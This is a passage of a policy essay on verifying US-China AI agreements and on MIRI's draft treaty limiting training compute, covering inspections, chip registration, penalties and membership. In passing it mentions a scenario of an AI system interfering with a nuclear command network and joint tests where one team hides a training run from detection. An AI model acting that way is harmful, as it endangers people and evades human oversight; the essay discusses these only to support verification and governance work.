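Each government would be in both positions, so each would have to make all of these concessions. The mismatch at the American site shows how the approaches could work together. Infrastructure would reveal the mismatch, a proof might explain it without a visit, and people would deal with whatever remained. Oversight could begin first because it needs no new machines, but it exposes the most information. Proofs expose the least, but nobody can yet produce them for a large training run. Shih and colleagues stress that the methods differ in maturity and need more research, testing and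 discussion with governments and industry.

### When each government would sign

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the condition that each must be sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. Verification could supply that confidence, but it would not give either government a reason to want an agreement if that government expects to win the AI race.

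Daley thinks both sides would value warning if they expect AI development to continue, if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, and if an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise would cost more than secrecy is worth. A simple model shows how much depends on the second condition. Suppose an agreement would prevent surprises altogether. Without one, a government has a chance *p* of being the one that surprises the other, which is worth *G* to it, and otherwise it suffers a surprise, which costs it *L*. Living with the inspections costs *M*. The government does better on average by refusing to sign if

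*p* > (*L* − *M*) ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If leads are short, springing a surprise may gain a country little but force its rival into a frantic race to catch up. With *G* = 10, *L* = 40 and *M* = 1, a government should refuse to sign only if it thinks it has more than a 78 per cent chance of springing the surprise, so even a country that is somewhat ahead would sign. But if the first country to reach some level of AI stays ahead for good, the winner might gain 100 and the loser lose 100. The cut-off then falls to just under 50 per cent, and whichever country is ahead refuses. Both governments might refuse if each believes it is slightly ahead.

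The numbers are made up, but the result matches Daley's concession that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to join. Nobody knows whether either country will have a lasting lead. AI that speeds up AI research makes one more plausible, because a head start of a few months could grow, but copying, theft and the spread of ideas make it less so. A leader who is unsure might still accept the burdens of joining to get warning in case it is wrong about its own position.

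The country that is behind in AI has a different objection. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" as leverage for a mutual deal. Daley's agreement partly avoids this objection, since China could declare a training run of any size and still go ahead with it. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also feed Dong's suspicion that talk of safety is a way to shut out a competitor. If the United States is ahead, the government that needs persuading may be Washington rather than Beijing.

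*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the two countries should not attempt an agreement to declare large training runs in their present talks. It proposes a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, and would keep export controls out of the talks. This is more realistic for the next few months, but exchanging practices would not warn either side of a large training run. Any agreement that punished a breach by suspending market access would also bring trade back into the talks.

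### What could come first

Several steps would be useful even if the governments never signed an agreement. The easiest is to let technical experts from both countries meet. At the only round of official AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in 2024, Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, and the meeting achieved little. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in the 1988 nuclear test experiment, thought its main result was the chance to get to know American physicists, rather than the measurements (quoted in Steiger 2019, *Joint Verification Experiment*).

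The exchange of verification experts that Panda and McKeon propose could serve the same purpose. The experts could also start work on the definitions, which Panda and McKeon call "really annoying (and critical)". For Daley's agreement, they would have to decide which chips it covers and whether ten linked jobs at ten sites count as one training run. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes an unofficial dialogue whose members already help inform the official talks. The members have urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves leaders minutes to decide whether the other side attacked.

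Experts who meet regularly could move on to joint tests. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues consider verification methods one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to study together (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). For example, a better network tap does not make anyone's model more capable, though work on it could expose weak points in a data centre. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

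In a small first test, the two teams could rent a rack of chips in a third country. One team would hide a training job among ordinary requests while the other looked for it, and then they would swap roles. Daley wants such tests to measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The teams should agree in advance what kind of cheating they are simulating, disclose who is paying and let others repeat the work. A panel that both sides trust could publish the conclusions with their margins of error but keep the methods secret, so that the test would not teach others how to evade detection. The published conclusions would also make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection every time an agreement came close.

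Even friendly rivals find mutual checks awkward. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, and those two American companies have no military secrets to protect from each other. Washington and Beijing may get some practice from visits to each other's nuclear sites, which they were discussing in October, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Officials who had arranged what a visitor may see at a nuclear site would know a good deal about arranging a visit to a data centre.

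Equipment that both sides have vetted will take longest. Each side would want to read the design, either watch the manufacture or take apart a random sample, and guard the finished devices until they were installed. Harack and colleagues allow several months for simple network equipment, but they assume that the states are already cooperating. Seismologists had two decades to prepare the nuclear test ban. Daley argues that AI researchers need short cycles that they can revise, starting with separate national tests if joint ones are impossible. Separate tests would help each government judge the equipment, but one government's tests would not give the other a reason to trust a device it had never opened.

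## A treaty open to all states: inspectorate, membership and penalties

Daley's agreement would bind two countries and leave each free to train models of any size. A treaty that limited training everywhere would also need an inspectorate, rules on who joins and who pays, and penalties that work against powerful members. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, published in November 2025 and again at a conference in July 2026. It revises the treaty text from *If Anyone Builds It* and is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely, which could take decades.

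### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft limits the number of operations used in training. Developers could train freely up to 10^22 operations. They would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not go above 10^24. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, the limit on further training would be 10^23 operations. The treaty would treat any unauthorised run over a limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the verifier would not have to prove what the operator intended.

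These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones at that scale unless the treaty's technical body made an exception for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, register it and put it in a declared building under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If inspectors could not establish what a site's chips were doing,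 the operator would have to switch them off.

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, assuming faster, less precise arithmetic than in the earlier examples. But a hundred such clusters working together could reach 10^24 in about a week, and clusters that small are hard to find. Partly for this reason, the draft also restricts research into training one model across many sites.

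The treaty also restricts research into better training algorithms and more efficient chips. Each year, algorithmic progress has cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's number. After three more years at that pace, a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. To keep the same margin of safety, the treaty would have to lower its cluster limit from 16 chips to less than one, which would mean monitoring home computers.

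The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small group of them could work on a new algorithm with ordinary computers.

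### A council of two

In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce the bans. The November draft, which Scher co-wrote, gives more power to the two leading governments. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, decides everything by consensus. It appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which runs the inspections, and either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General can change a threshold alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

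A developer planning a run between the two limits would have to show the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The body could also demand copies of the model, including the finished version, which would give it far more access than checks that avoid the weights. Under one article, governments could not access models they did not train unless the owner agreed. Another would require the technical body to give Washington and Beijing "all information it receives or generates". Negotiators would have to reconcile these articles. A trusted cluster could make the copies unnecessary.

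If one state suspects another of a breach, it can ask for an explanation. The other state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. The Council can then order a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours and no more than 20 inspections a year in any one country. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

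Inspections are the weak point because both Council members must approve them, so either can keep inspectors out of its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an accused state has no vote on a challenge inspection.

But neither Council member could veto an attack. Any party with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, the party would first have to try measures such as sanctions. The Council would review the action only afterwards. If a veto kept inspectors out, governments deciding whether to attack would have to rely more on their own intelligence, which was badly wrong about Iraq in 2003.

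MIRI argues that governments would act against such a threat whatever a treaty's terms, and that explicit rules strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. Under these rules, the attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, hit only the facilities involved and stop once the threat ended. These limits are sensible, but giving inspectors a reliable right of entry would make force less likely.

### Objections and replies

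MIRI's draft defends a halt lasting decades, which many readers will find disproportionate, by pointing out that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, far more risk than governments tolerate in other industries. It concedes that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially. But nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and governments could end a long halt early. MIRI also doubts that AI could do the safety research quickly, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust. MIRI's argument will not persuade anyone who thinks the risk is far below 10 per cent.

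A second objection is that the treaty leaves the chips in place, so a government that broke it could start a banned training run at once. Scrapping the chips and their factories might give other countries a decade or more to respond. MIRI's proposal would keep them because existing AI is useful, and would rely on verification and the threat of intervention. MIRI admits it is hard to predict how well these measures would work against secret state projects.

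The draft also assumes that running existing models will do little to advance AI research. MIRI made that judgement in August 2025 and warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Models have improved a great deal since, so a treaty signed now would probably have to check what models are doing as well as whether anyone is training them.

Another concern is the concentration of power. MIRI accepts that governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers and gathers chips in a few places. It replies that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, and that narrow powers, shared control and transparency would limit abuse. This reply offers little to other countries, because the United States and China could amend the treaty by mutual agreement, while the rest could only make recommendations.

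Companies could keep selling access to existing models, and the draft encourages research on specific uses such as drug discovery, which would preserve some of AI's benefits. This would help less if the next medical advances come from more capable general-purpose models. MIRI acknowledges the lost benefits, the costs to industry and the end of the American lead, and considers them justified.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) responds to the more basic objection that governments lack the political will for such a treaty. It argues that political will for a policy is often missing until a crisis or a shift in public opinion suddenly creates it. That is a reason to have a draft ready, but it is not evidence that governments would choose this one.

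### Milder designs and what states could verify

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". As the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* explains, members would pause AI development only when AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Until then, countries would still benefit from new models. But the institutes might notice the danger too late, and governments would have to agree on whose institute decides.

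In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes leaving more to national regulators. They could approve risky projects in advance and collect reports on how data centres are used, while an International AI Agency monitored the regulators. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would support this by making access to advanced chips depend on membership. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

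Harack and colleagues call Belfield's kind of arrangement indirect verification. International bodies already judge national civil aviation regulators this way, and governments send experts to assess each other's controls on money laundering. Indirect verification lets the inspected state protect its secrets better but gives the verifier less reliable information. It would suit a country whose government is honest but whose companies may be dishonest.

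Harack and colleagues also rate how well states could verify different kinds of AI agreement.

| Kind of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
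| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" are that a country sharing chips or knowledge must accept the risk of misuse. MIRI's training limits belong in the fourth row, and its rule that unverifiable chips must be off would let them begin before the table's "No" becomes a "Yes". The conditional treaty would need the same checks once a pause began. Agreements near the top of the table are easier to verify but would do little to stop dangerous training. They could still make a treaty attractive, because members could start sharing chips and knowledge years before they could fully check each other's training.

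### What other countries would ask

A country without a large AI industry would first want to know who the inspectors are. MIRI's draft gives the main roles to Americans and Chinese. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, argues that countries without leading AI companies make more credible verifiers, because they have no companies to favour and no advanced programme that could use stolen secrets. It recommends Australia, though it acknowledges that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. Inspectors from many such countries would be easier to accept. Each state could reject individual inspectors, as it can under nuclear safeguards, but should not be able to reject them all.

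Under the draft, only Council members pay. This spares poor countries the expense, but either the United States or China could cripple the inspectorate by withholding its share. The OPCW spreads its costs across all its members, with rich countries paying most, and a similar scale would make it harder to cut off an AI inspectorate's funding. In a post about countries that stay outside the treaty, MIRI suggests that wealthy members should also help poorer ones pay for their own monitoring.

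Access to data is more lopsided. Every member would report its chips, but only the United States and China would be entitled to everything the technical body learns. Other governments might accept this more readily if the raw records stayed with the inspectorate and all members received the same pass-or-fail results.

In return, members could own and import AI chips, and their chip purchases would be approved by default. MIRI also suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, but no article of the draft guarantees a country any computing time. A fixed share of that time would give a small country a better reason to sign. Under nuclear safeguards, states similarly accept inspection in return for keeping access to civilian technology.

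States outside the treaty would normally get no AI chips or chip-making equipment, a much broader trade ban than the one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI would also ban imports of their AI services. These states could still rent chips inside member states, where inspectors would be watching. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States, and MIRI proposes a similar arrangement for AI.

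The draft's checks bind every member, unlike the IAEA's optional Additional Protocol. But the technical body could use less intrusive methods at sites important to national security, and MIRI concedes that countries may see this as unfair. A state that leaves would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The other members could hold a small importer of chips to these terms, but could hardly force the United States or China to comply.

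### Three routes to wide membership

The best argument for starting with the United States and China is that no limit will last without both. MIRI estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause that others ignored might last a couple of years. Two governments can also negotiate faster than 190, and most countries with many AI chips depend on trade with one or both of them.

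MIRI's draft describes a possible path in stages, as a scenario and not a recommendation. The two governments would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test the checks together only after these steps. The incident channel of September 2026 is a small part of the second stage. The drawback is that other countries would join a treaty they had not helped to write.

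A coalition of willing states could start before the United States and China agree to join. MIRI argues that partial membership can work because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. A coalition could therefore keep new chips from outsiders, whose existing stock would wear out. The coalition MIRI proposes includes both the United States and China, but a smaller one could still inspect its members' data centres, find the flaws in its methods and offer other states a working system. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, has already signed the Paris Declaration. Without China, however, the coalition would look like another form of export control and give China more reason to build its own supply chain.

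A UN negotiation would give smaller countries the most say, and they are more likely to respect rules they helped to write. It can also proceed despite a single government's objection. As the Lowy Institute recalls, talks on the nuclear test ban stalled in 1996 because one state could block a consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. But adoption does not oblige any state to join, and the test ban is still not in force thirty years later. Taiwan also has no seat at the UN.

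The routes are compatible. A coalition could try out inspections while the United States and China negotiate limits, and the UN could then open the result to everyone. The two powers would have to leave seats on the council for other countries from the start, since they would have little reason to give up control later. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) think it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out what they want from AI. They suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime, which would fit the early stages of any of these routes.

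### From a question to a cut in chip supply

When evidence is doubtful, an open treaty needs a response that becomes firmer if the doubts persist and that no single country can block. The table gives one possible version, for a council larger than MIRI's. The deadlines for explanations and inspections come from MIRI's draft, and the voting rule for inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 30-day power extends the power over thresholds that MIRI's draft gives the Director-General.

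| Step | What prompts it | Who decides | What a veto would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation within five days | Records or sensors that disagree | Any member | Stop the question |
| Extra sensors and reruns | A late or unconvincing answer | The head of the inspectorate | Leave inspectors with the same doubtful evidence |
| Inspection within 24 hours | Continued doubt | Any member, unless three-quarters of the council object | Keep inspectors out |
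| Suspect chips switched off | Refused entry, or computing nobody can explain | The head of the inspectorate for 30 days, then two-thirds of the council | Let a banned run finish |
| No new chips | A confirmed breach, or refusal to switch chips off | Two-thirds of the council, without the accused state | Keep deliveries going |

Switching off chips comes before cutting supply because a country that receives no new chips can still use its old ones. A large site could pass 10^24 operations within hours, while a supply cut would take years to have much effect. A supply cut would also hurt importers far more than the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, or China, which makes some of its own.

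MIRI's rules would add to this inequality. Under them, a technical body must approve every transfer of chips, and either Council member, the United States or China, can veto that approval. Either could therefore block chip transfers to a third country without any finding against that country, and could also block any joint penalty against itself.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens if nobody reaches a decision. A veto protects an accused state when a council must vote to punish it, but would shut down the state's chips if they needed a regular licence to keep running. Harack and colleagues describe licences issued jointly by several states, with each state holding a cryptographic key. If every key were necessary, any one holder could switch off another country's AI industry. Requiring five of seven keys would prevent that, and would also stop an accused state from licensing itself.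 But the chips would have to resist tampering by their owners. MIRI thinks this would take two to five years to develop, plus time to replace or adapt existing chips.

The heavier penalties should be based on evidence that both sides can measure. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that other experts can check, while no method for predicting harm from an AI system is as widely accepted. Missing chips, unexplained power use or a refusal to let inspectors in would justify a cut in supply better than a disputed opinion that a model is dangerous.

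If a state ignored every step, the council could refer it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Members would then have to decide for themselves whether to keep selling chips to that state.
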